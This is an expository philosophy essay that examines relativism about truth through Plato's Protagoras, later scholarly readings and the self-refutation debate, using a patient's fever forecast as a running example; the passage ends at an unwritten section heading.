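# Relativism about truth and the probabilist reply

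## What it means to say that truth is relative to persons

Relativism about truth is the view that a claim can be true for one person and false for another, with no further fact about which of them is right. Protagoras, in the fifth century BC, is usually considered its first advocate, and philosophers have argued about it since Plato attacked him. One modern reply draws on probabilism, the view that beliefs come in degrees and that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. According to this reply, what settles a question is the same for everyone, though people may differ greatly in how confident they are because they have seen different things and started from different assumptions.

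### A patient, a physician and a thermometer

At nine in the evening, a sick man and his physician disagree about whether his temperature will reach 38.0 °C by midnight, as measured by a thermometer they both accept. He gives it a probability of 0.2, and she gives it 0.7. The case is adapted from Plato's *Theaetetus*, which is available in English translation in the Perseus Digital Library. In Plato's version, the ordinary man expects a fever, the physician expects none, and neither gives a probability.

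These two people can differ in many ways that don't involve relativism. Their sensations differ, since he shivers and feels cold, while she feels heat when she touches his forehead. Their evidence, meaning the information each has that bears on the question, also differs. She has seen a blood test, while he knows that he took a tablet for the fever at eight and has forgotten to tell her.

The numbers 0.2 and 0.7 are credences, or degrees of belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the term, someone who is 80 per cent confident that something will happen has a credence of 0.8 in it. If the physician's credences obey the laws of probability and her credence that he will reach 38.0 °C is 0.7, her credence that he will stay below it is 0.3.

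A prior is the credence a person has before a given piece of evidence arrives. Suppose the physician's credence was 0.5 before she read the blood test and 0.7 afterwards. Then 0.5 was her prior with respect to the test, and 0.7 will be her prior with respect to the thermometer reading at ten o'clock. The patient may have started with a much lower credence because, in his experience, his colds never turn into fevers. Two people can therefore end the evening with different credences because they learned different things, started with different priors, or both.

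Truth doesn't become relative to persons because two people have different credences or reactions. If her credence that something will happen is 0.7 and his is 0.2, each can accept that the other has that credence. If he shivers, that is a fact about him, and she has no reason to dispute it. His credence of 0.2 measures how sure he is that the event will happen. It is not a small amount of truth, and it doesn't settle whether the event will happen.

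### What the relativist adds

Stating the relativist's thesis requires two more terms, "proposition" and "empirical claim". A proposition is what someone says or believes, as distinct from the act of saying or believing it. If the physician writes her forecast on the chart and a nurse repeats it aloud in another language, there are two acts and one proposition. Philosophers give propositions several roles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* raises the doubt whether any one kind of thing could fill them all. Only two of the roles matter here. Propositions are what people believe, and they are what is true or false in the first place. An empirical claim is a claim whose truth bears on what someone could observe. Someone who says that it will snow today, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Relativism*, can test this by watching the sky,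 and someone who says that the patient will reach 38.0 °C can watch the thermometer.

Now suppose that midnight has passed, and she is convinced that his temperature reached 38.0 °C while he is convinced that it did not. Most people would conclude that one of them has made a mistake, perhaps by misreading the display or sleeping through the reading at eleven. A relativist about this claim holds that it is true for her and false for him, and that there is nothing more to find out. Plato's Socrates describes the same possibility when he asks whether both opinions might prove right, so that the man has a fever as far as he is concerned but not as far as the physician is concerned.

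The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* treats the grammar of "is true" as central to the thesis. The predicate seems to have one place to fill, like "is asleep". The relativist thinks it has two, like "is a neighbour", since a neighbour is always somebody's neighbour. On this view, "P is true" is short for "P is true for X", where X may be a person, a culture or a scheme of concepts. When X is a single person, the view is a form of subjectivism, and the sickroom case calls that form into question.

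The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides relativism about truth into the claim that every statement has its truth-value relative to some standpoint and the claim that no standpoint is metaphysically privileged over all the others. Even a firm believer in objective truth might accept the first claim alone, by equating objective truth with truth from a God's-eye view. Critics object to the second. If some standpoint did outrank the patient's and the physician's, whatever was true from that standpoint would be the truth about the patient's temperature, and "true for him" would mean little more than "what he thinks".

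Some people could not entertain the physician's forecast because they have no notion of a degree Celsius. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as weak relativism, in which a truth in one framework may fail to be true in another simply because nobody there can express it. In strong relativism, the same judgment is true in one framework and false in another. Only strong relativism is at issue between the patient and the physician, because they understand each other.

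The phrase "true for me" is a poor guide to relativism about truth, since in ordinary talk it tends to mean something weaker. Lynch, in *Is Truth Relative?*, takes it to be usually shorthand for "I believe it, you don't", plus a wish to change the subject. MacFarlane (2014), in *Assessment Sensitivity*, collects other uses that don't commit the speaker to relativism. A researcher who reports that a result is "true for dogs" means that a generalization holds of dogs. Someone who says that for Sarah, a creationist, a fossil is less than 5,000 years old is reporting Sarah's opinion. If a patient says "it's true for me that I have no fever" and means only that he believes it, the physician can agree with what he says.

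### Scepticism, fallibilism and words like "I"

Scepticism is the view most easily mistaken for relativism, partly because both can start from the same two premises. Lynch gives these as the claims that people have different beliefs about what is true and that nobody can step outside all beliefs to check which are objectively true. The sceptic infers that there is an objective fact about who is right but that we cannot discover it, whereas the relativist infers that there is no such fact. The two views are close enough that the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus argued that everything is relative and concluded from this that we should suspend judgment about what objects are like in their own nature.

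The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* defines scepticism about a field of propositions as the claim that suspending judgment is the only justified attitude towards them, and it distinguishes versions by how large the field is. A Humean sceptic would grant that the patient knows that he feels cold and what the thermometer shows at nine, but not what it will show at midnight, because that rests on inference from past cases. A Cartesian sceptic also denies that he knows what the thermometer shows at nine, and grants him knowledge only of how things seem to him. A Pyrrhonian sceptic denies him even that. Each view is more drastic than the last about what he can know, but none implies that his temperature reaches 38.0 °C for one person and not for another.

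Fallibilism is much milder and far more popular. It is the view that no belief is ever conclusively justified, so there is always some room for rational doubt. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism*, most epistemologists accept it, and most of those who do are not sceptics. Rescher's *Fallibilism* (1998) describes knowledge in natural science as available but always provisional. A fallibilist physician may be quite confident of her forecast and still check it with a thermometer.

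Two misreadings make fallibilism seem closer to relativism than it is. One takes it to mean that all our beliefs are false, rather than that any of them might be. The other confuses it with the idea that things could have gone differently, as when a patient's temperature could either rise tonight or stay the same. Fallibilism concerns the grounds people have for their beliefs, so it applies even to a forecast that came true. It also requires that there be something to be wrong about. According to Lynch, to the extent that we think there is objective truth about a subject, we must admit that we can always be wrong about it.

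Some words change their reference with the speaker. If the patient says "I am cold" and the physician says "I am not cold", both can speak truly, and nobody thinks they disagree, because "I" refers to a different person each time and so they have asserted different propositions. "Here" and "now" also shift with context. MacFarlane used to keep a note for his office door reading "I'll be back in a minute", which expressed a truth on some days and a falsehood on others. Every theorist of language accepts that such words exist, and accepting it does not commit anyone to relativism.

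Ordinary descriptive words can shift too, though less visibly. How tall something must be to count as "tall" varies with the conversation, and the same is probably true of "fever". If the patient's family calls anything over 37.5 °C a fever while the physician waits for 38.0 °C, then "he has a fever" can be true when they say it and false when she does, even with the same reading. The example therefore names a temperature. Even the number depends on the scale, since 38.0 °C is 100.4 °F, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the relativity of temperature to a scale as a kind that philosophers do not normally have in mind when they discuss relativism. Fixing the person, the night, the thermometer and the scale removes these shifts, and the relativist's thesis is about the proposition that remains.

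Whether that proposition is true depends on what happens during the night. This kind of relativity is harmless too. Logicians routinely say that a proposition is true or false relative to a possible world, a complete way things might have been. MacFarlane's example is the proposition that dodos are extinct, which is true in the actual world but false in possible worlds where they survived. Truth in this sense depends on how things are, and the patient and his physician live in the same world unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

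### How much is relative, and what

A global relativist says that every claim is true only relative to some framework. A local relativist says this about only one kind of claim. Suppose the patient and the physician both try the hospital broth, and he finds it tasty but she does not. A local relativist about taste can say that "the broth is tasty" is true relative to the patient's palate and false relative to the physician's, and still hold that there is a plain fact about the patient's temperature. MacFarlane similarly defends relative truth for several kinds of talk while remaining convinced that there is an objective world that science can come to know.

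According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, local relativists tend to argue from features of a particular subject, such as aesthetic standards or the way people use the word "tasty", and global relativists from general considerations about truth. Local relativism is much more common in current debate. Global relativism applies to empirical claims like the one about the thermometer, while a relativism confined to taste does not.

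One local relativism concerns claims about the future, but it does not give the patient and the physician separate truths, because it makes truth relative to the moment of assessment. *Relativism* (2011) gives the example of Themistocles, who says that there will be a sea battle tomorrow when nothing yet determines whether there will be one. On the relativist treatment, his assertion is inaccurate as assessed at that moment, and accurate as assessed a day later if the battle has happened. A forecast about midnight could be treated the same way, but at five past midnight the patient and the physician would be assessing it from the same moment, with the same three hours behind them.

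Relativism about justification is a separate doctrine. It holds that whether a belief has good grounds depends on a system of standards, that there are several such systems, and that nobody can show without circularity that one of them is best. The standard example is the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine over the motions of the planets. On the relativist's reading, each side had its own rules for what counted as evidence. Suppose the physician goes by blood tests and published case series, and the patient goes by his grandmother's rule that shivering means the fever has already broken. A relativist about justification would say that each forecast is reasonable by its own standards and that there is no neutral way to rank those standards. She could still hold that the thermometer will prove one of them right. Relativism about justification therefore does not entail relativism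 about truth, though many writers who accept the first go on to accept the second.

The patient and the physician can thus differ in their sensations, evidence, priors, credences, and perhaps even their standards of good reasoning, while there is a single fact about what the patient's temperature will be at midnight. The relativist and the probabilist disagree about whether only beliefs and their grounds vary between persons, or whether the truth of the claim itself does too.

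## The relativist's case

### Protagoras and the wind

The fullest account of Protagoras's relativism comes from an opponent, Plato. In his *Theaetetus* (1921, in Harold North Fowler's translation), Theaetetus suggests that knowledge is nothing more than perception, and Socrates replies that Protagoras held the same view but put it differently, writing that man is the measure of all things. Socrates takes this to mean that things are for each person as they appear to that person. For example, if a wind makes one person feel cold but not another, Protagoras would say that it is cold for the first person and not for the second, rather than that it is cold or not cold in itself.

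Relativism is attractive for things like wind. If someone opens a window in a sickroom, the patient may find the draught cold while the physician finds it pleasant. Neither seems to have made a mistake, and it would be odd for the physician to tell a shivering patient that the draught isn't really cold. Socrates goes further on Protagoras's behalf, concluding that if the wind is, for each person, as that person perceives it, then nobody's perception can be false, and perception has a good claim to be knowledge.

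Socrates then gives a theory of perception, joking that Protagoras taught it to his pupils in secret and gave the public only the slogan. In this theory, everything is in motion and nothing has any quality by itself. When an eye meets a stone, the two produce what Plato calls twins: whiteness, which makes the stone white, and sight, which makes the eye a seeing eye. Neither would have come about if the eye or the stone had met something else. Whiteness therefore belongs to neither of them alone, and is peculiar to that perceiver on that occasion. Taste works the same way. Wine is sweet to Socrates when he is well and bitter when he is ill because, as Plato has him explain, the sick Socrates is a different perceiver, and he and the wine produce something different together.

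Dreams and madness look like counterexamples to relativism, since some dreamers believe they are flying. Socrates answers that we spend half our lives asleep and are as confident then as when awake. Theaetetus cannot think of any proof that he and Socrates are not dreaming their conversation, and he agrees that it would be absurd to decide which state's beliefs are true by counting the hours we spend in each.

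MacFarlane, in *Pinning Down Plato's Protagoras* (2024), explains that Protagoras needs such an elaborate theory because he claims that perception never errs, even in illness or madness. A simpler theory that made coldness, or truth, relative to each person would be enough to show that two people can both be right about the wind. But if a quality and the perception of it always come into existence together, no one can have the perception without the quality.

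### Four meanings of "true for me"

The claim that the wind is cold for one person, A, and warm for another, B, can mean several things. MacFarlane separates these meanings by asking what each person believes and what would make the belief correct. On the everyday view, which he calls objectivism, there is one wind, which A believes is cold and B believes is warm, and at most one of them is right. Protagoras clearly rejects this view, which leaves four readings.

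Coldness might be a relational property, like being larger than something. In that case, A believes the wind is cold-for-A, and B believes it is warm-for-B. Both beliefs are true absolutely, meaning true no matter who considers them. They don't contradict each other, because one wind can have both properties. Similarly, Plato mentions that six dice are more than four and fewer than twelve, which we can accept without a special theory of truth.

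Alternatively, A and B might be feeling different things. On this reading, which the scholar Gail Fine defends, each of them perceives a private object that exists only for that person at that moment. A believes that A's wind is cold, B believes that B's wind is warm, and again both beliefs are true absolutely. They don't contradict each other, because they are about different objects.

Under moderate and radical relativism, the wind and the plain property of being cold stay the same for everyone, and truth varies instead. A believes that the wind is cold and B believes that it is warm, so they believe incompatible things about the same object. The proposition that the wind is cold is true relative to A and false relative to B, and neither belief is true absolutely.

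Moderate and radical relativists disagree about what A should think of B's perception. A moderate relativist calls a perception accurate if its content is true relative to the person who has it, and regards this as an absolute fact about the perception. A must therefore admit that B's perception is accurate, although A would be mistaken to share it. A and B believe incompatible things, but neither has to find fault with the other. A radical relativist thinks accuracy itself depends on who is assessing the perception. A judges B's perception by what is true relative to A and must call it inaccurate, and B must say the same about A's. In this case they fully contradict each other, and there is no neutral verdict. In his earlier work, MacFarlane reserves the name "truth relativism" for this radical version.

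Only moderate and radical relativism make truth relative to persons. Someone who believes in absolute truth can consistently accept relational properties. If a patient complains that a draught is cold, the physician and everyone else in the hospital can agree that it is cold-for-him.

Plato's Protagoras may not have been a relativist about truth in the sense that matters here. He uses the phrase "true for", which Fine takes to mean "true in the opinion of". MacFarlane, following the classicist Myles Burnyeat, objects that this would reduce the doctrine to the claim that whatever a man thinks, he thinks. But MacFarlane also doubts that the phrase expresses relative truth. Plato begins with "cold for" and moves to "true for" only several pages later, without explaining it. MacFarlane suggests that "true for" is shorthand. Protagoras wants to say that whenever the wine appears to A to have some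 quality, it has that quality for A. Saying that whatever appears to A is true for A is a convenient way to cover every quality at once. The words "for A" would then apply to the quality rather than to truth.

The other evidence is mixed. Private objects fit the text poorly, since Socrates speaks of the same wind and says that the wine itself becomes bitter. Radical relativism also fits poorly, because each person would call other people's perceptions inaccurate, whereas Protagoras counts everyone's perceptions as knowledge. Moderate relativism has a subtler difficulty, because we normally assume that people can know only what is true. If A grants that B knows the wind is warm, A has to accept that it is warm, but for A it isn't. Protagoras could avoid this by requiring only that what B knows be true for B, but no passage shows whether he would.

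MacFarlane concludes that relational properties and moderate relativism fit best, and that Plato may not have had a precise enough idea of a proposition to choose between them. Ordinary talk about "what someone said" is too flexible to settle the choice. If David says on Monday, "It is a beautiful day," we can count Sarah as saying the same thing when she says on Tuesday, "Yesterday was a beautiful day." On another occasion, we might instead count Manuel, who says on Tuesday, "It is a beautiful day." MacFarlane also argues that Plato shared Protagoras's account of what perceptions of the physical world are about, and rejected only the claim that they amount to knowledge.

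The wind example shows that a person's condition affects how things feel. The relational reading accommodates this with the ordinary notion of truth, so the example by itself is not an argument for relative truth.

### Why experts are worth paying

If everyone's perceptions and opinions are true, there seems to be no reason to pay for advice. Plato has Socrates ask why Protagoras didn't declare a pig or a baboon the measure of all things, since they have sensations too. Socrates also asks why Protagoras deserved his large fees if each pupil was already the measure of his own wisdom. Discussion would be a waste of time, because people would be trying to refute opinions that could not be wrong.

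Plato has Socrates defend Protagoras, who was dead by then. In this defence, Protagoras accepts that some people are wiser than others. Food tastes bitter to a sick man and is bitter for him, while for a healthy man it tastes and is the opposite. The sick man isn't ignorant, and nobody could make his perception truer. But the healthy man's condition is better, and a physician can use drugs to bring about that change. A teacher does the same with words, and a farmer does something similar for sickly plants. Good orators make beneficial things, instead of harmful ones, seem right to a city. The new appearances are "better than the others, but in no wise truer", and people who can produce them earn their pay.

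This is a good answer for the taste of food. If the patient's broth tastes bitter and the physician's medicine makes it pleasant, she has helped him without correcting any mistake. The patient also agrees that he is better off, since he disliked the bitterness. The answer is less clearly good for cities. Protagoras holds that whatever seems right to a city is right for it as long as the city thinks so. But a city may be content with harmful laws before the orator arrives, and then it is hard to say for whom the new laws are better. If they are better only for those to whom they seem so, the orator has merely changed the city's mind. If they are better whatever anyone thinks, Protagoras has admitted a truth that doesn't depend on how things seem.

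The physician's skill raises a difficulty too. She has to know which drug will make the broth taste pleasant tomorrow, and that is a forecast rather than a report of how anything tastes to her tonight. Socrates himself suggests that the doctrine might be most defensible in a more modest version, which covers what is hot, dry or sweet but allows that some people know better than others about health and disease. Protagoras could then keep his claims about the draught and the broth but would probably have to give up his claim about the fever.

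### Disagreements that never end

Many modern relativists start from disagreement rather than perception. Well-informed, honest and intelligent people disagree about some questions for generations, even when they get more information. Some relativists conclude that each side could be right from its own point of view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this conclusion appeals to people who hesitate to accuse other cultures, or their own, of being wrong on a large scale, because it spares them from having to say who is in error.

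Different views alone are not enough for this conclusion. Martin Kusch, who has defended a version of relativism about justification, distinguishes three kinds of relativist in his *Introduction* to a handbook of relativism. A descriptive relativist reports that cultures have fundamentally different standards. A methodological relativist adds a rule for research, such as the sociologist David Bloor's rule that we should explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. Both can accept that one of the cultures is absolutely right. Only the third kind, the normative relativist, denies this. Anthropologists can therefore study witchcraft and medicine impartially without deciding that both are true.

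The fact that a dispute cannot be resolved doesn't show that it has no answer. Suppose that the nurse has lost last Tuesday's chart, and that the patient and the physician remember differently whether his temperature reached 38.0 °C that night. They may argue for years without any further evidence turning up. Hardly anyone would infer that he had one temperature for the physician and another for himself. The case does support the claim that each of them may be justified in trusting a different memory.

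Relativists do better with questions for which we have no idea what a lost chart would look like. Many of them point to taste, where people seem to disagree without anyone being at fault. Morality is their other favourite example, but there relativism tends to explain away the disagreement it started from. The philosopher Jussi Suikkanen, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, considers whether it is right to push one man off a footbridge to save five others. Utilitarians say yes and followers of Kant say no. Both sides already admit that the act is right relative to the utilitarian framework and wrong relative to the Kantian one. If that were all there was to rightness, they would have nothing left to argue about.

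Carol Rovane, a philosopher at Columbia University, accepts this consequence and builds her relativism on it. In *Moral Dispute or Cultural Difference?* (2015), an essay for the *New York Times* philosophy series The Stone, she points out that when two people disagree, one affirms what the other denies, so if both are right, they weren't disagreeing. She imagines herself as an American who made a fortune on Wall Street, never married, and disappointed her parents by having no children. In a village in the Punjab she meets Anjali, already a grandmother, whose parents arranged her marriage when she was very young. Anjali says we must all defer to our parents' wishes, and the American says she had no such obligation.

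On Rovane's account they have not contradicted each other. Anjali is talking about a set of special family duties, for which she has a word the American had never heard. The American is denying that her parents had a right to dictate her major decisions. Each can come to regard the other's belief as true without adopting it as a truth to live by, because neither could live the other's life. Rovane calls this attitude "disengagement rather than disagreement". She thinks such moral truths hold locally rather than universally, but are objective in that people can misunderstand their own principles. This lets her criticise practices such as honour killing, since participants may be wrong by the standards of their own culture. She would have to say they were right only if their culture had no standard that condemned the practice.

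Rovane's account is usually called the "alternatives" view because it concerns truths that do not conflict but that no one can embrace together. It avoids the puzzle of how two people can contradict each other and both be right. But it is not clear that the account requires anything to be true for one person and false for another. A believer in universal morality could say that everyone ought to meet the obligations that their own family arrangements create, and that these arrangements differ. Paul Boghossian gives a parallel from table manners in *Epistemic Relativism*. Slurping noodles is rude in the West and can be polite in Japan, and the single rule that one should follow local custom explains both. Rovane would deny that any such rule covers the whole of morality, and she may be right.

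Her view gives little support to relativism about empirical claims. She does not extend it to the natural facts that scientists investigate, because scientists' beliefs are too closely connected to separate one body of truths from another. The patient and the physician also cannot disengage from each other, because they are talking about one body and one thermometer and have to decide together whether the patient needs treatment.

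### Standpoints and standards

Some relativists argue from the premise that nobody can step outside every language and culture to compare beliefs with the world. The American pragmatist Richard Rorty applied this idea to the quarrel between Galileo and Bellarmine. Bellarmine was willing to endorse Copernican astronomy as a device for calculation, as long as Galileo did not insist that the Earth literally moved. Rorty argued that Bellarmine was not being illogical, because the standards by which we now dismiss Scripture as evidence about the planets did not exist yet and took hold because Galileo won.

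Rorty rejected the label "relativist" for almost his entire career. Tartaglia, in *Does Rorty's Pragmatism Undermine Itself?*, quotes him as defining relativism as the view that every belief on a topic is as good as every other, and adding that no one holds it. Rorty also reasoned that if nobody can stand outside every culture, nobody is in a position to declare all cultures' standards equally valid. He instead endorsed the standards of the modern liberal West outright, and called this position ethnocentrism. Tartaglia still considers him a relativist about justification, because on Rorty's account Galileo's arguments are good arguments for us, as Galileo's heirs, but were not good arguments for audiences before Galileo won.

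None of this implies that it was true for Bellarmine that the Earth stood still. Rorty never suggested that Bellarmine's astronomical beliefs were on a par with Galileo's, and he insisted that Galileo was right.

Other relativists ask what could justify the standards themselves. Howard Sankey, who is not a relativist, has set out what he regards as their best argument, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* summarises it. To justify any rule for forming beliefs, such as trusting what we see in good light, we must appeal either to another rule, which also needs justifying, or to the rule itself, which is circular. Since this is true of every rule, no rule is better justified than any other. Beliefs can then be justified only by the rules people in a given place actually use, so justification is relative to those rules.

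Critics have attacked both halves of this argument. J. Adam Carter objects that it assumes, without argument, that justification cannot come to a satisfactory end, run on forever, or consist in beliefs supporting one another. Markus Seidel asks why the argument should lead to relativism rather than scepticism. If all rules equally lack justification, the natural conclusion is that none of them justifies anything, and it is a mystery how local use could supply the missing justification.

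Kusch notes that few relativists believe all systems of standards are equally valid, although critics regularly attribute this view to them. A relativist who denies only that there is a neutral ranking of these systems can let the physician call her blood tests better than the grandmother's rule, provided the physician admits she is judging by her own methods.

Boghossian doubts that even relativism about justification is coherent. Suppose one system contains the principle that a certain kind of evidence justifies a belief, and another contains the denial of that principle. If nothing is ever justified absolutely, the principle is false and its denial is true, so the two systems cannot be equally correct. Besides, someone who says that a belief is justified according to some system is only reporting what the system implies, and people who reject the system can agree.

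Tartaglia replies on Rorty's behalf that a relativist can tie standards to purposes. The principle that we should trust our eyes would then mean that doing so is useful for predicting and controlling our surroundings. Bellarmine, who cared about preserving the Church and the cultural order of Europe, had other purposes and so other standards. This reply makes relativism about justification more defensible but also limits it, because people who share a purpose can compare their standards by how well they serve it. The patient and the physician both want to know what the thermometer will show at midnight. If the patient's grandmother's rule and the physician's blood tests give different forecasts on a hundred such nights, they can count how often each was right.

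A related argument starts from the physicist Pierre Duhem's point that evidence alone never dictates a single theory, since incompatible theories can fit the same observations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relativists infer that people choose between such theories by their interests and local preferences. This argument is again about why people are entitled to believe what they do. If two theories predict different midnight readings on the thermometer, the actual reading will fit at most one of them without revision to the theory.

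### Tolerance

Outside philosophy, people often become relativists for moral reasons. They think that every way of life deserves respect on its own terms, and that calling one outlook objectively superior is arrogant. Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher of science, gave this view a political form when he described a free society as one that gives all traditions equal rights.

Opponents reply that if all values are relative, then tolerance is valuable only to people who already value it, and a relativist has no argument to offer a fanatic. Feyerabend and others answer that they recommend relativism because it makes people more flexible, less dogmatic and better citizens, not as a theory of all truth. But a belief's good effects are not evidence that it is true. Relativism may also have bad effects. The philosopher Maria Baghramian suggests that it encourages a lack of conviction and carelessness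 about evidence.

Tolerance does not seem to depend on relativism either, although Kusch regards the question as open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Joshua Knobe and Shaun Nichols on a Christian child who discovers other religions and realises that she might easily have grown up in a Hindu household. That thought can make her less sure that her own religion is right and more tolerant of people who follow another, while she still believes that there is a truth about the matter.

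Equal rights for traditions are rights for the people who follow them. The physician should listen politely to what the patient's grandmother taught him about shivering and let him decide about his own treatment, whether or not his temperature reaches 38.0 °C.

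## Why the position is hard to state for empirical claims

Most of the relativist's best examples concern taste, morals or standards of reasoning. Global relativism also applies to empirical claims, such as the claim that a patient's temperature will reach 38.0 °C by midnight. Relativists have to state this view before anyone can weigh the evidence for it, and Plato argued that Protagoras could not state it without giving it up.

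### Plato's self-refutation argument

Plato starts by observing that nearly everyone believes some people are wise and others ignorant, and that by ignorance they mean false opinion. People show this belief when, in a war, an illness or a storm at sea, they look to those who know more than they do and treat them almost as gods. Socrates then argues that some opinions must be false. If all opinions are true, so is the common opinion that some are false. If not all opinions are true, some are false.

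This refutes anyone who thinks that all opinions are simply true, but Protagoras held that each opinion is true for the person who has it. Socrates respects this difference when he turns to Theodorus, a mathematician who has agreed to answer for his friend Protagoras. He says that Theodorus's opinion is true for Theodorus and false for the many people who reject it. He then applies Protagoras's doctrine, that man is the measure of all things, to itself.

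If nobody believed Protagoras's doctrine, not even Protagoras, it would be true for nobody. This follows only if a claim can't be true for a person who doesn't believe it, and scholars disagree about whether Protagoras had to accept that. Erginel (2009), in *Relativism and Self-Refutation in the Theaetetus*, argues that Protagoras did, because a man is not the measure of a truth that holds for him even though he has never thought of it.

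Socrates says that if Protagoras believed the doctrine and most people did not, then it is more false than true, in proportion to the numbers on each side. Few commentators defend this step. Each additional opponent makes the doctrine false for one more person but leaves it just as true for Protagoras as before.

The next step made the passage famous. Protagoras grants that everyone's opinions are true, and his opponents believe that his doctrine is false. He must therefore grant that their opinion is true and his own is false. His opponents don't think they are in error, and he has to grant that they are right about that too. Everyone therefore disputes the doctrine, beginning with Protagoras, and Socrates concludes that it is true for nobody, "neither to anyone else nor to him".

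The words "for him" drop out at the start of this step. A page earlier, Socrates had carefully stated the doctrine as the view that whatever appears to a person is so for that person. Now Protagoras grants that all opinions are true, without specifying for whom, and the qualifier returns only in the conclusion. If the qualifier is kept throughout, Protagoras grants that his doctrine is false for his opponents, which he can do while still believing it.

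Gregory Vlastos thought that Plato had made a careless mistake. Burnyeat finds that hard to believe. Plato has just had Protagoras complain about unfair debating tricks, and has brought in Theodorus, an educated adult, so that nobody can accuse Socrates of bullying a boy. It would be odd to follow this with an argument that depends on leaving out two words.

Fine answers that nothing is missing. On her reading, Protagoras thinks that all beliefs are true absolutely, and the argument refutes him. But she also credits him with private objects in the case of the wind, and MacFarlane points out that Protagoras could do the same here and say that his opponents, though they use the same words, deny a different doctrine from the one he believes. Fine can reply that only perception has private objects, so opinions about the doctrine do conflict. Erginel objects that Plato would then win so easily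 that the doctrine was hardly worth refuting.

Burnyeat restores the qualifier and argues that the conclusion still follows. If everything a person believes is true for him, he lives in a kind of private world that his beliefs always describe correctly. Socrates believes that he doesn't live in such a world. According to Burnyeat, if relativism isn't true for Socrates, it doesn't hold of Socrates' beliefs, so a doctrine meant to cover everyone has an exception. Fine replies that what is true in someone's world need not be true of that world. For example, a book that is itself a novel can describe a society in which nobody has ever written one.

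Erginel thinks Plato deliberately left open whether Protagoras's doctrine is true absolutely or only for those who believe it, because Protagoras faces a problem either way.

Suppose Protagoras's doctrine, that whatever a person believes is true for that person, is absolutely true. By its own rule it is also false for Socrates, who rejects it. The same proposition is then both true and false, and "true" has to mean two quite different things. Protagoras could exempt the doctrine from its own rule, but then he would also have to exempt everything that follows from it, such as the claim that a draught is cold for the patient if and only if the patient believes that it is. There is a truth like this for every person and every opinion, so man would be far from being the measure of all things.

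Erginel argues that the self-refutation argument is also sound against the version of relativism on which the doctrine is true only for those who believe it. This version seems to put relativism and its denial on an equal footing, since each is true for its own adherents. But Erginel argues that anyone who pictures Protagoras in one private world and Socrates in another has already described the situation as a relativist would, and has implied that Socrates doesn't realize he lives in a private world.

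He makes a strong case against the absolute version but does not seem to refute the relative one. A relativist can admit that she describes the dispute from her own point of view, since she thinks everyone describes everything that way. But she can no longer present that description to an undecided listener as neutral.

### Whether a global relativist can be consistent

The philosopher Steven Hales tried to turn the charge of self-refutation into a formal proof, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Relativism and the Foundations of Philosophy*, a review of his book on the subject, sets out. He defines relativism and its opposite as follows:

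- Relativism: for every proposition, there is a perspective in which it is true and another in which it is not.
- Absolutism: at least one proposition has the same truth-value in every perspective.

Nobody disputes the half of the proof showing that relativism can't be true in every perspective. If it were, it would be a proposition with the same truth-value everywhere, which would make absolutism true and relativism false.

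The other half supposes that relativism is true in some perspectives and not in others. In a perspective where relativism is not true, absolutism is true, so it is true in that perspective that some proposition holds in all perspectives. Hales then needs the further principle that if something is absolutely true according to one perspective, it is absolutely true. Given this principle, some proposition holds in every perspective, so relativism is false.

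Kölbel (1999), in *Saving Relativism from Its Saviour*, shows that without this principle the second half is a fallacy. Every proposition varies in truth-value according to the relativist's perspective, but at least one does not according to the absolutist's. These statements describe what holds in two different perspectives, so they conflict no more than the statements that a patient expects to recover and that his wife expects him to die. Hales gets a contradiction only by moving from "according to some perspective, every proposition varies" to "every proposition varies".

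The principle parallels a rule of S5, a standard logic of possibility and necessity, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. That rule holds if every possible world is possible relative to every other. Hales connects perspectives by a similar relation, which he calls commensurability, and his principle holds if that relation is symmetrical and transitive. But he writes that "there is no deep fact about commensurability", and Kölbel infers that a relativist may give the relation whatever properties she likes. She has good reason to reject the properties Hales needs, since they would let an absolutist's perspective determine what holds in hers. *Is Global Truth-Relativism Self-Refuting?* also attributes Hales's result to a faulty principle.

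The consistency is easier to see in a small model that Erginel quotes from the philosopher T. Bennigson. Suppose there are only two perspectives, a relativist's and an absolutist's, and one sentence, "He reached 38.0 °C." From the relativist's standpoint, the sentence is true in her perspective and false in the absolutist's, while from the absolutist's standpoint it is false in both. Relativism about the sentence is then true in the relativist's perspective, absolutism about it is true in the absolutist's, and neither perspective contains a contradiction.

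Hales's remedy was to replace relativism with the weaker thesis that whatever is true is true in at least one perspective. This is consistent, but Kölbel notes that the strictest absolutist could accept it, because a proposition that is true in every perspective is true in at least one. He finds the original definition too strong for a different reason. If every proposition is true in some perspective, then contradictions are true in some perspectives, and it is hard to see why anyone would care about those perspectives. Kölbel instead defines a relativist about truth as someone who adds perspectives to the account of truth and denies that only one of them is correct.

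Kölbel takes an objection about assertion more seriously. People normally tell others things so that they will believe them. If truth varies with perspective and no perspective is the correct one, a listener can't tell whether to believe what he hears. Kölbel replies on the relativist's behalf that the listener needs only some reason to think his perspective resembles the speaker's on the point in question. This reply works well enough when one relativist talks to another, but badly when a relativist tells Socrates that truth is relative, because their perspectives differ on that very point.

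Protagoras could say that he is trying to change how things appear to Socrates, as he claims wise men do, rather than reporting a fact. Erginel cites John McDowell's reply that Socrates would then have no reason to find the doctrine interesting.

MacFarlane's account of assertion serves the relativist better. Moruzzi explains in *Assertion, Belief and Disagreement* that, on this account, a person who asserts something commits to withdrawing it if someone later shows that it is untrue relative to the asserter's perspective at that time. A relativist can sincerely assert her thesis on these terms. She can even argue for it from premises that Socrates accepts, and if she persuades him, it becomes true for him too. But until then she can't tell him that he is missing something, since by her own account the thesis is false for him.

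Global relativism is therefore consistent, but its supporters have an awkward relationship with everyone else. MacFarlane, who is a relativist only about certain kinds of talk, states his theory in a language in which no truth depends on who is assessing it. A relativist could similarly avoid the awkwardness by holding that all empirical claims are relative and that this doctrine is itself an absolute truth of philosophy. Plato's self-refutation argument does not refute that position, because the doctrine no longer applies to itself.

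### The regress

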